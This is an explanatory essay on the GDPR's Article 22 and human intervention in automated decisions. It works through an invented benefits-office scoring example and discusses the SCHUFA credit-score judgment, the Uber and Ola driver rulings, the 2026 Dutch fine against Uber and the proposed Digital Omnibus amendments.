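# Human Intervention in Automated Decisions and the Design of Systems People Can Contest

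## Automated decisions and the people on each side of them

An automated decision is an outcome about a person that software produces or largely determines. Banks refuse loans this way, employers reject job applicants, platforms deactivate workers' accounts and public offices suspend benefits. The software may or may not use artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the European Union's own institutions, uses the term both for systems that learn from data and for those that only apply rules somebody wrote in advance.

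European legislators have tried for almost fifty years to keep people involved in automated decisions. The central provision today is Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people, in some circumstances, the right to demand human intervention and to contest the outcome, which means challenging it on grounds that the organisation must answer. Lawyers and computer scientists still disagree about how much the person who intervenes must do, and whether human intervention helps at all.

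### From data to action

Most automated decisions pass through four steps. The software takes in data about a person, such as income records or past payments. It uses the data to compute a score, usually an estimate of how likely it is that, for example, a borrower will default or a claim is false. It then compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that somebody in the organisation has chosen. A score on the wrong side of the threshold triggers an action, such as sending a refusal letter or stopping a payment. Simpler systems skip the score and apply a rule directly to the data.

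In an invented example, a benefits office screens 10,000 claims every month, 300 of them from people who are not eligible. Nobody in the office knows which 300. Software scores each claim and flags those above a threshold, and each flag suspends payment. It flags 240 of the 300 ineligible claims, but also 485 of the 9,700 eligible ones.

| | Flagged, payment suspended | Not flagged, payment made | Total |
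|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Eligible claims | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Of the 725 people whose money stops, only 240, or 33%, are ineligible, though a supplier could truthfully say that the software catches 80% of ineligible claims and wrongly flags only 5% of eligible ones. Eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by about 32 to 1, so that 5% comes to 485 people. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The software sorts 9,455 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or just under 95%, but an office that paid everybody without screening would be right about 9,700 of them.

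None of this proves that the office should switch the software off. The 240 correct suspensions save public money, and a manager may think them worth some mistakes. Raising the threshold means that fewer eligible people lose their payments but more ineligible claims get through, and lowering it does the reverse. The data can show the consequences of each setting but not which consequences the office ought to accept, so whoever picked the threshold made a decision about all 10,000 claimants before the software had scored any of them.

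People can therefore be involved at several points. Staff choose the data and set the threshold before the system runs. A caseworker can examine a flag before the payment stops. Someone can look at the case again after the suspension, usually because the claimant has complained. The EDPS says oversight can matter most while the system is running, since an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. It gives the example of a welfare system that detects a conflict between someone's income records and their declared income, and passes the case to an operator. The invented office starts out with no such step, so once its staff have chosen the threshold, a flag leads straight to a suspension.

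### Decision subject, controller, reviewer

The decision subject is the person the decision is about, here the claimant. The GDPR uses the broader term "data subject" for anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, whether or not a decision follows. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for the decision. The benefits office is the controller even if it bought the software from a contractor. A reviewer is a person, normally employed by the controller, who examines an automated output before or after it takes effect.

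Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns against treating the controller and the reviewer as the same party. The controller carries the legal duty, and the reviewer acts as its agent, perhaps with little training or with prejudices of their own. The decision subject has to take whichever reviewer the controller supplies, with, in her words, "no influence over its quality". The decision subject may not even know that there is anything to review. The EDPS points out that people are not always aware that a decision about them was automated, and that this adds to the power the organisation already has over them.

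Human intervention here means an act by a person on the controller's side that can change an automated decision or the system that makes it. A claimant's phone call to a caseworker who can only read the screen aloud does not count as human intervention.

### What Article 22 provides

The first of Article 22's four paragraphs, as the European Union adopted them in 2016, gives everyone a right not to be bound by a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person. The decision must also produce legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Stopping a benefit clearly meets that condition, because it changes what the office pays to someone with a legal claim to it. The word "solely" is harder to interpret. It broadly covers decisions taken without meaningful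 human involvement, even if a person formally signs them, and courts have since had to work out how far it reaches.

Paragraph 2 lifts the rule in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU law or the law of a member state authorises the decision, and also lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
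- the person has given explicit consent.

An online lender would rely on contract or consent. A benefits office would normally need a statute.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must, at a minimum, provide human intervention when people ask for it, let them put their side of the case and allow them to contest the decision. Under paragraph 4, decisions made under any of the exceptions may use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and again with suitable safeguards. This restriction would apply to an office that uses health data to decide disability benefits.

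The invented office falls into a gap between these paragraphs. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, observes that paragraph 3 spells out its minimum only for contract and consent. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the measures, and on a literal reading it could leave out a right to contest. The Article 29 Working Party, the body in which national data protection authorities then met, took the same minimum to be implicit there too. Sarra grants that a common minimum would make a controller's duties easier to plan for, but thinks the wording is plainly against it. The authorities do have some support in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble. In the version reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, safeguards should be in place "in any case" and should include human intervention, a chance to challenge the decision and an explanation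 of it. Article 22 never mentions an explanation, and a recital guides the reading of an article but cannot add a duty that the article leaves out.

A claimant may have other protection. In *Minding the machine*, a study of Article 22's predecessor, Bygrave (2000) expected the rule to affect private firms more than public bodies, at least in countries where administrative law already gave people broad rights to appeal officials' decisions. Any gap in Article 22's protection would matter most where a statute that authorises automated suspensions also restricts those appeals.

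Commentators also disagree about whether paragraph 1 creates a right that people must invoke or a prohibition that binds the controller from the start. The text uses the word "right", but Levitina and Sarra both read it as a general prohibition. Sarra argues that automated processing is too fast and too large in scale for a rule that depends on individuals objecting. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* similarly describes such processing as permitted only where one of the exceptions applies. This matters considerably to the 485 eligible people whose payments the office stops each month. If Article 22 is only a right, those who never hear of it get no benefit from it, whereas a prohibition would require the office to have a legal basis before it runs the software on anybody.

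All this concerns the EU. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left, but according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, it has since replaced Article 22 in its version with Articles 22A to 22D.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Legal limits on automated decisions are older than the commercial internet. The French parliament adopted the final text of a bill on computing, files and liberties on 21 December 1977, and it became law the following January. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of them. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR descends from this rule for administrative and private decisions.

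Article 3 of the French law gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them, whether or not an official had also taken part. If a person disputed a record, the organisation holding it had to prove that it was accurate, unless the person had supplied the information or agreed to its supply.

Few countries copied these provisions until the EU passed its Data Protection Directive in 1995, which obliged member states to write similar rules into national law. Bygrave traces the European Commission's reasons. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them, and feared that institutions would come to judge them by their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also worried that officials would lean on a computer's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible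 character" and abdicate their own responsibility, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. For loans, the Commission's remedy was deliberately one-sided. A bank could approve an applicant on the score alone, but after a bad score it might hold back its final answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The invented benefits office, by contrast, stops payments before staff study the case.

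As adopted, Article 15 of the 1995 directive was narrower than the Commission's reasoning. It covered only decisions based on processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave counted four conditions, all of which had to hold, and compared the right to a house of cards. He was unsure whether it would cover a pension decision based only on income and assets, though he thought there were solid grounds for including it. The only safeguard Article 15 named, and only as an example, was an arrangement for the person to put their point of view. Member states could choose how to implement the rule. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which follows much EU law without being a member, gave people a right they could choose to exercise. The present argument over Article 22 therefore has a precedent in national law.

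The GDPR added human intervention and contesting to the named safeguards and dropped the phrase about personal aspects. On an ordinary reading of "including profiling", the rule now covers a decision that merely adds up someone's income, although Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, still describe the article as limiting decisions based on profiling. They find it stronger than its predecessor on its face, but then raise doubts. The GDPR clearly weakened the rule in one respect by making consent a ground for automated decisions, which it had not been in 1995.

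### Almada's thesis

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argued that a right to human intervention is ineffective if it applies only at the end of the process. He found it unclear whether the right, as the law stood, covered only decisions made without any human involvement or every decision that automation effectively shapes. Even where the right clearly applied, he argued, people might lack the information they needed to use it, or the person who intervened might introduce new biases. He concluded that proper protection is feasible only if a means of contesting decisions is required at every stage of a system's life, from design onwards. He called this approach contestability by design. It parallels privacy by design, the principle that engineers should protect personal data from the outset. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes his minimum requirement,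 that "users and third parties" should be able to seek human intervention effectively. A welfare adviser acting for a claimant would count as a third party.

Even if all 485 wrongly suspended claimants complained and a caseworker corrected every case, each claimant would still have gone without money for a time, and the same threshold would produce about as many wrong suspensions the next month. Many would not complain. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey of social media users by Sarah Myers West in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply.

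The volume of work is a weaker argument against human review here. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, warns that review may be more than any team can manage, and that may well be true for a large platform. But the benefits office has 725 flags a month, about 35 each working day, which a modest team could review.

Almada's "only if" is a strong claim, and it is open to objection. A claimant who kept receiving her payment until a caseworker had examined the flag would be fairly well protected, regardless of who chose the threshold or how. But somebody would have to build that pause into the system before it ran, so a good part of his point still holds. The objection leaves open whether claimants should also have a say in the threshold itself. Almada favours participatory design, in which the people a system is likely to affect help design it. In the office's case, they could ask,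 before the first payment stopped, why 485 wrong suspensions were acceptable for the sake of 240 right ones.

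## When a decision counts as solely automated

Under Article 22(1), claimants at the invented benefits office are protected only if the office makes a decision about them, the decision is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. If any of these conditions fails, Article 22 neither forbids what the office does nor entitles the claimant to human intervention, though the office may still have duties under administrative law and the rest of the GDPR. Organisations therefore dispute individual conditions. A German credit agency argued that it only supplied information and made no decisions. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has argued that its staff took part in decisions about drivers and that some suspensions were too brief to affect them significantly.

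### A score as a decision: the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR does not define "decision". The word ordinarily means a choice that settles something, so every suspension at the benefits office is a decision, because the flag stops the money. Every payment that the software lets through is presumably a decision too. Paragraph 1 does not distinguish welcome outcomes from unwelcome ones, although the 9,275 claimants whom the office pays have little reason to complain.

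The word becomes harder to apply when one firm computes a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed such a case in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes it as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The case involved SCHUFA, a private German company that tells lenders and other clients how creditworthy a consumer is. SCHUFA groups each person with people who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

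A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order anything further. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

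The Court answered yes. Its reasoning, in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), comes down to these steps:

1. Article 22 applies to acts that have legal effects for a person and also to acts that affect the person similarly significantly. Recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure". "Decision" is therefore a broad term.
2. It is broad enough to include the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan.
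3. SCHUFA produces that result by profiling, and does so automatically.
4. Lenders draw "strongly" on the result. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.
5. The score therefore affects the consumer at least significantly.
6. Where a score plays this determining role, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

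The Court's third step takes only one paragraph but is important. Because the Court examined the score and not the refusal, the role of the bank's employees did not affect whether the decision was "solely" automated. If a loan officer reads every file with care and agrees with the score nearly every time, the score could still be SCHUFA's own solely automated decision on the Court's reasoning. The officer's conduct would count only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

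The fourth step is a finding of fact, which the CJEU accepted from the Wiesbaden court without testing it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Wiesbaden court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception to Article 22 covered it, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions of that exception. The court had already expressed serious doubts that the German statute on scoring, the obvious candidate for an exception, would qualify, because it regulates how scores are used but not how they are produced.

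A second argument supports this reading of the text. The Court feared that if a score were only a preparatory act, firms could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving a gap in legal protection. OQ could not then demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have taken no decision. She might demand it from the lender, but lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

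An obvious objection is that calling a score a decision stretches the word, since SCHUFA neither grants nor refuses loans and has no contract with the consumers it scores. Nathan Genicot welcomed the ruling on Verfassungsblog but pointed out an odd consequence, which is that whether a score is a decision now depends on what the buyer does with it. The same person's score would be a decision if a bank refuses everybody below a cut-off, but not if the bank treats it as one consideration among several. SCHUFA must tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data or soon after, before it can know how a future landlord, employer or insurer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores to consumers however the scores are used.

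The objection is a fair point about language, and the first two steps do not really answer it. They show that the term is wide, but a wide term can still exclude a forecast. The argument from the gap is stronger, though the Court could perhaps have closed the gap differently, by holding the lender responsible for its refusals and leaving it to buy only scores it can explain. That would have kept the ordinary meaning of "decision". It would also have made OQ's protection depend on each lender's bargaining power against the agency, and it would have left the agency, the only party able to correct its own method, outside Article 22. On balance the Court's reading looks defensible, though it creates some uncertainty for firms that sell scores. The Court did not say what share of refusals makes reliance "strong".

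Two of the Court's other findings directly affect the benefits office. The Court called paragraph 1 "a prohibition in principle", which binds a controller even if nobody invokes it, and this settles the dispute about whether people have to claim the right. The Court also held that a statute authorising automated decisions must provide at least the safeguards that paragraph 3 lists for contract and consent, which rules out Sarra's literal reading. A legislature also cannot authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles, such as the accuracy of data and the need for a lawful ground.

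Courts and authorities have since applied Article 22 to other scores. PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising and data law, lists an Austrian ruling in September 2025 against automated credit indicators and a Berlin judgment in August 2026 against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### Significant effects: selection for a check, and a place in a ranking

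A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties. It affects a person "similarly significantly" if it changes their circumstances about as much without changing their legal position. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, even though nobody has a general right to a loan.

Suppose now that the benefits office changes its procedure so that a flag no longer stops the payment and only places the file in a queue for a caseworker to look at. The 485 eligible people whom the software wrongly flags keep receiving their money, and most may never learn that they were flagged. Being in a queue probably does not affect anyone as much as losing a month's income does.

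In an August 2025 letter to the responsible state secretary, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) (a request to draw up a plan), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the Dutch tax administration to check all its automated selection tools against Article 22 and the ban on discrimination. The authority accepts that a controller need not always have a person intervene before an automated decision, in particular when the eventual decision has no legal or otherwise significant effect. When selecting someone as a risk does have significant consequences, those consequences may begin only after meaningful human intervention. The selection must also not automatically bring other significant consequences. Without a specific statute, the authority considers automated risk selection permissible only under these and similar conditions.

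At the benefits office, whether the prohibition applies depends on what happens while a file waits for a caseworker. If the office pays as usual until the caseworker has decided, the flag is probably outside the prohibition. If it holds the payment back "pending review", the flag has the same effect as before, whatever the office calls it. Cases in between are less clear, such as a flag that requires a claimant to bring a year's bank statements to an interview. A flag might also stay on record and lower the claimant's chances in another scheme, which seems to be the kind of side effect the authority's last condition is meant to address.

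The letter also shows how little an organisation may know about its own tools. The tax administration reported using more than 100 selection tools. For more than half, it had based the criteria on general experience or had not documented the grounds. Some tools had no human intervention, and for others the administration did not know whether there was any. The authority wanted a plan by 1 December 2025, and asked the administration to run the same checks on every new tool before using it.

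This approach is somewhat vulnerable to the SCHUFA reasoning. If inspectors confirmed nearly every selection, a court could find that they draw strongly on the selection, which would make the selection itself the decision. The Dutch authority's insistence on meaningful human intervention reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a careful inspector may also agree with a good selection tool most of the time.

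The effect of software is harder to see when it ranks people. Suppose an employer's software sorts applicants by estimated suitability, and a recruiter reads from the top until she has enough people to interview. The software rejects no one, but the recruiter never opens the files of the applicants near the bottom. She took part in deciding about the applicants she read, while the ranking alone kept the others from being considered for an interview. Recital 71 mentions "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" alongside refused credit, and that description fits the unread applicants fairly well. A recruiter with a pile of paper applications might also stop halfway, but no automated evaluation would have put anyone at the bottom.

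Whether a low position in the list counts as a decision depends on how far down people read, so the difficulty Genicot found with credit scores also arises here. The employer can know whether it will read ten applications or all of them, but the supplier of the ranking software cannot. A cut-off that the employer fixes in advance is much easier to classify than how far a recruiter usually reads.

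European regulators have now also considered recommender systems, the software that chooses what a platform shows each user. On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national data protection authorities work together, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The DSA, or Digital Services Act, is the EU's law on online platforms. The Board writes that it "cannot be excluded" that presenting specific content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences for people.

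That sentence is cautious, and it does not mean that every news feed now needs a legal basis under Article 22. The order in which someone sees holiday videos has little effect on their life. A feed that never shows a group of users the vacancies they are looking for might have a much greater effect, and it would then resemble the recruiter's unread files. Similarly, according to PPC Land, choosing which advertisement a person sees generally lacks the necessary effect, but suspending an account may well have it.

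### "Solely": the person who set the threshold and the clerk who signs

If "solely" were read literally, Article 22 would apply to almost no decisions. People wrote the benefits office's software and chose its threshold, and if that work counted as human involvement, no decision would be solely automated.

A decision can be solely automated even when people wrote the whole policy it applies. There is a serious argument for counting the person who set the threshold, since she has far more influence on the results than any caseworker. But she has never seen a claim. She decided what the office does with people whose scores exceed some number, not whether a particular claimant, whose income record may contain a typing error, should lose her money. The safeguards in paragraph 3 let people argue about their own case, and involvement that ends before the case begins cannot serve that purpose.

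A clerk who signs every output is in the opposite position, because she sees each case, or at least its number, but contributes nothing to the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary in Dutch, summarises the guidelines of the European data protection authorities as requiring that human involvement be more than symbolic and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. The clerk clearly doesn't meet that standard. If she signed all 725 suspensions every month, she would be confirming 485 that are wrong.

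Her rate of agreement would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, because a conscientious reviewer would hardly ever overrule software that was nearly always right. An outsider needs to know what the reviewer did, which was the issue in the litigation between Uber and its drivers.

### The Amsterdam rulings of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against ride-hailing companies, two against Uber and one against Ola. A group of London drivers had brought the cases with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union, and Dutch courts heard them because both companies run their European business from the Netherlands. The drivers wanted information about the software that managed them. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for the logic behind automated decisions, but the court held that this part of Article 15 applies only to decisions that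 meet the conditions of Article 22. The drivers therefore had to show that the decisions were solely automated and significant, even though they were asking only for information.

In one of the Uber cases, the company had permanently closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software detected signs of fraud and a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, using its own knowledge and experience. Two members of the team had to agree before an account was closed. The district court accepted this as "meaningful" human involvement, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

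The Court of Appeal did not. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that people in its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it did not show that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in the case or heard their side. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had told them the closures were final.

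The district court and the Court of Appeal worked from much the same description but reached opposite results because they required different evidence. The district court accepted a protocol that provided for two human votes, while the Court of Appeal wanted to see what the people had done in actual cases. It found against Uber because of what the company had failed to show, and a company with good records of its reviewers' investigations might have won. Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers, understandably presents the outcome as the rejection of a defence based on "humans in the loop", but the ruling is narrower than that.

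The other two cases widened the range of decisions that Article 22 can reach. The drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set the price of a ride in advance, and how Ola calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The district court had considered at least one of these influences too small to be significant. On appeal the drivers obtained most of what they wanted, although the court refused one driver's request. Since the right to this information depended on Article 22, the appeal court was in effect treating the allocation and pricing of work, as well as dismissal, as solely automated decisions with significant effects. A single ride makes little difference to a driver, but these decisions together affect the driver's whole income.

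Metikoš regards the rulings as a partial victory. He objects to the link with Article 22, because software can play a crucial role in a decision that a person ultimately makes, and the people affected have just as much interest in knowing how it works. He points out that in 2020 the Austrian authority granted such a request even though the processing was not fully automated. The SCHUFA judgment, eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, addressed part of his concern by allowing software's output to count as a decision of its own when its contribution is decisive enough.

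The drivers won, but they did not get their information immediately. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling. According to Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the company incurred a penalty of 584,000 euros.

### The fine of August 2026

A separate complaint led to a much larger sum. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the GDPR made the Dutch authority responsible for the investigation, and the CNIL cooperated with it. The Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros on 17 August 2026 and announced the decision on 21 August.

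The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports 171 complainants and describes two practices. Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when they detected suspected fraud. They also did so when customers' ratings were too low, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

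The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Article 22 applied because there was a "complete absence of human intervention" and a driver with a blocked account could no longer carry passengers or earn money from the platform. Somebody at Uber must have chosen the rating below which an account closed, but that evidently did not count as intervention. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

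Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. On suspected fraud, it told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. This argument concerns how much the temporary blocks mattered and does not deny that software imposed them. On low ratings, Uber says that it has never automated permanent deactivation and that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. In a statement reported by Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, it also says that the authority looked at "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

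The argument that the blocks were brief seems the weaker of the two. A driver who cannot work for a few days loses those days' income even if the account is later restored, and the claimant at the benefits office whose rent is due in the meantime is in the same position. A later review may shorten the harm, but the block has already taken effect without one. It is unclear how short a block must be to fall below the threshold, though an hour might well be short enough. The dispute about ratings is harder to assess from outside because it depends on internal records. The Amsterdam ruling of 2023 is a reason for some caution about Uber's assurances of human review, though that case concerned permanent closures for fraud, and the 2026 finding on fraud covers only temporary ones.

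On proportionality, Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two practices, so it is not the number of drivers the software suspended, and the authority has not published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about 44.5 billion euros. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. According to Sterling, it would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the 1.2 billion euros Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

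Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet. According to the official summary dated 8 October 2026, Uber has stopped the infringements. The company is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines that came from the same French complaint, one of 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers properly and one of 290 million euros for sending their data outside the EU. Large GDPR fines are often reduced or annulled on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the total value announced since 2018 had been annulled or was under challenge. PPC Land also thinks the Uber case would have looked different under the new wording of Article 22 that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

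## Requiring a person beforehand or allowing a challenge afterwards

Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts before anybody at the company had looked at their cases. Legislatures can broadly respond to this problem in two ways. They can ban solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions, and otherwise require a person to decide before anything happens. Or they can permit such decisions and give the people affected a right to challenge them afterwards. The European Union has the ban, although its exceptions work much like the second approach. The United Kingdom dropped the ban for most decisions in February 2026.

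### The 725 flags under each rule

Suppose the benefits office works under a ban and no exception applies. A flag can no longer stop a payment, so the office keeps paying each of the 725 flagged claims until a caseworker has examined it and decided. If she takes a month over each file and always decides correctly, which is optimistic, the office makes 240 payments to ineligible people that an immediate suspension would have avoided, and the 485 eligible people lose nothing.

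Under a right to challenge, the flag stops the payment at once. The office saves the 240 payments, and 485 eligible people go without theirs. They have to find out what happened, write to the office and wait. If the office needs a month to answer, even someone who complains on the first day misses a payment.

| | Ban: a caseworker decides before payment stops | Right to challenge: payment stops at the flag |
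|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The office | The claimant |
| Who bears a month's delay | The office, which makes 240 improper payments | 485 eligible claimants, who each miss a payment |
| What happens if nobody acts | All 725 keep receiving money | All 725 stay suspended |
| Files that caseworkers read | 725 | Only those of people who challenge |

For each month of delay, an office that suspends payments first and allows a challenge afterwards wrongly withholds about two payments for every one it rightly withholds. Leaving staff costs aside, an office that prefers this approach must think one improper payment is at least as bad as two missed ones. If better software still caught 240 ineligible claims but wrongly flagged only 48 eligible ones, the office would rightly withhold five payments for each one it wrongly withheld, and immediate suspension would look much more reasonable.

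The two rules differ most when nobody acts. Under the ban, a backlog costs the office money, and the office has the files, the staff and a reason to clear it. Under the right to challenge, inaction leaves the claimant without money, and the claimant often knows least about what went wrong. Suppose one in five of the 485 eligible people challenged and every challenge succeeded. The office would restore 97 payments and leave 388 eligible people without money. Of the 628 suspensions still in place, 62% would be wrong, so a manager who took the lack of complaints as a sign of accuracy would be badly mistaken.

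A ban can also go too far. If each payment the software approves also counts as a decision, a literal ban would make caseworkers read all 10,000 claims, and the 9,275 people the office now pays promptly would have to wait. The European Commission's 1992 remedy for bank loans avoids this problem by requiring human involvement only for bad scores.

### Article 22 and the Digital Omnibus

Since the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 of the GDPR has been read as prohibiting solely automated decisions in principle. But a controller that falls under one of the exceptions (contract, authorising law or explicit consent) may let the software decide, and the person can get human intervention and contest the decision only afterwards. Article 22 therefore contains both rules, and the scope of the exceptions determines which one applies to a given person. If a statute authorises the office's suspensions, its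 725 claimants have only a right to challenge them, unless the legislature has added other protections.

A change to an exception can therefore matter as much as a change to the ban. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and digital services. It would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating paper from February, reproduces the Commission's wording. Under that wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. For contracts, the decision must be necessary for entering into or performing the contract, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

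Much of the criticism concerned the switch from a right "not to be subject to" automated decisions to a statement of when controllers may take them. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objected that the provision would cease to be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise wrote that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. This is overstated as a matter of logic, because "you may not, unless" and "you may, only where" allow exactly the same things if the conditions are the same. But courts might read the conditions differently, since judges tend to construe exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may be less strict about the conditions attached to a permission. People would also lose wording that states the protection as their right.

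The wording on contracts would have changed more. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on Article 22 treat automated processing as unnecessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist. A small lender with forty applications a day could hardly pass that test, because two employees could read them. Under the Commission's text, the decision itself has to be necessary, and it no longer matters whether a person could have taken it. A lender always has to decide whether to lend before it can sign a loan, so on that reading the exception would cover practically every decision a firm makes on the way to a contract.

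One limit remained in the Commission's accompanying recital, under which a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. This compares automated solutions only with each other, not with having an employee read the file.

The proposal left paragraph 3 unchanged, so a refused applicant could still have obtained human intervention and contested the decision. In effect, borrowers, insurance customers and perhaps platform workers would have relied on the right to challenge a decision instead of the ban. This is also why PPC Land thought the case against Uber would have looked different under the new wording. Uber could have argued that policing fraud was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, and the Dutch authority could not have replied that staff were able to do it. The amendment would not have affected the benefits office, which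 has no contract with its claimants and needs a statute either way.

### What became of the proposal

The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the Omnibus on 11 February 2026. Nine days later the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, circulated a first compromise that deleted the new Article 22 and its explanatory recital. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion, noting that the Commission's version might have made automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings, and recommended that governments refuse to reopen the matter.

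They partly reopened it within two months. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, reports a second compromise that keeps "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as several governments had demanded. But the compromise also restored recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way of making it. In May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the presidency added to that recital a reminder that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. The draft in Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, contains both the reminder and the clarification about contracts.

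So the Council had moved the Commission's idea from the article to the preamble. That weakened it, since a judge who thought that "necessary" plainly excludes cases a person could handle might disregard the recital. But the Court of Justice relied on a recital in SCHUFA to give "decision" a wide meaning, and a lender's lawyers would certainly quote recital 38. Mikolaj Barczentewicz (2026), who favours reform, argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more power of interpretation with the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. His point is about the package in general, but it fits the history of Article 22 well. Neither side would get what it wanted, and the authorities would go on deciding how much automation a contract needs.

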